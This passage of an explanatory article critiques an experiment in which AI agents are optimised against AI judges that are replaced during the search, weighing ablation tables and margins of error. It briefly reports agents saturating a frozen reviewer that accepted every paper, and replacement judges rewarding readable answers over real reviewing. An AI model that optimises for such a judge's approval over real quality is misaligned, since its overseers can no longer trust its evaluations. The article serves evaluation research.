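Iacob and colleagues argue that each new judge is stricter than the last, so the agents follow a curriculum. They compared the ranking of agents before and after each change of judge using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In a control run that kept the old judge's scores, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above. When the system erased those scores, the correlation fell well below 1 and stayed there.

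Erasing results would lower the correlation at first even if the new judge were identical to the old one, because a ranking based on fewer results is noisier. The correlation should then recover as results accumulate, but it did not, so the new judges seem to have ranked the agents differently. The reordering cannot show whether the agents they ranked higher were better.

Some replacement judges were easier to satisfy, while the paper reviewer and the last DeepSWE reviewer became stricter. The first replacement reviewer on Polyglot was told to pass a patch if the evidence was balanced. A later one was told not to invent objections from missing context, and to pass broad mechanical changes that were consistent with one another. These more lenient rules may be good, since they brought the reviewer's decisions closer to human ones.

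### Removing one part at a time

Iacob and colleagues also ran versions of the paper experiment without replacement, without the adversarial pool and without erasure. To save money, they used Nemotron 3 Super, a weaker model than GPT-5.5, for these runs. The figures come from the search itself, not a held-out test, and have 95 per cent margins of error.

| Version | Writer's acceptance by its own judge | Reviewer's accuracy on the anchor |
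|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.1% ± 3.5 | 95.0% ± 10.3 |
| No adversarial pool | 89.5% ± 13.7 | 91.2% ± 7.4 |
| No erasure | 90.0% ± 10.7 | 92.9% ± 10.8 |
| Judge never replaced | 100.0% ± 1.7 | 78.2% ± 4.4 |

In the last row, the frozen reviewer stopped being useful as a judge once it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, because no further edit could raise the writer's score. It agreed with only 78 per cent of the conference's decisions. The writer's judge in the paper baseline was so harsh that it accepted almost nothing. Neither experiment included a fixed judge that was both accurate and demanding.

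The margins for the other three rows overlap almost completely, so these runs do not show that erasure or the pool made the reviewer more accurate. The run without erasure did have other problems. One judge lost its place and then regained it, replacements stopped as old scores piled up, and the search kept returning to the same versions. These problems are a reason to erase old scores, even though final accuracy was no lower without it.

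The advantage of replacing the reviewer is probably smaller than it looks. In the run without the pool, the reviewer scored 91.2 per cent by getting 52 of 57 verdicts right. Judging by the margins of error, the full system's reviewer was tested on only about 20 verdicts, and the frozen reviewer on more than 300. Some of the gap of 13 to 17 points is therefore likely to be luck, because the replacement reviewers were tested so little. The model was also unreliable enough that some replacements rewarded reviewers for producing readable answers rather than for reviewing well.

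A smaller experiment on proofs comes closest to separating the effect of the changing judge from that of the shared workspace. It had a budget of 1,024 tests and used Nemotron 3 Ultra throughout. One control, called coupled HGM, let the prover's and the grader's code evolve together but kept the same judge for the whole search.

| Version | Grader's agreement with human marks | Prover's score out of 7 |
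|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.3% | 3.60 |
| Coupled HGM, judge fixed | 65.7% | 3.05 |
| No adversarial pool | 58.8% | 3.14 |
| Judge never replaced | 56.0% | 2.64 |

Coupled HGM produced a grader almost as good as the full system's, so a good grader did not require a judge that changed during the search. The full system's prover scored about half a point higher than coupled HGM's, although a model again did the marking.

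But the versions in the second and fourth rows both had a fixed judge, and their scores differ by nearly 10 points for the grader and 0.4 for the prover. Some of that may come from other differences between the two searches. If it is mostly chance, the full system's half-point advantage could be chance too. Finding out would require running each version several times, as the researchers did for the robots, and having people mark a sample of the proofs.
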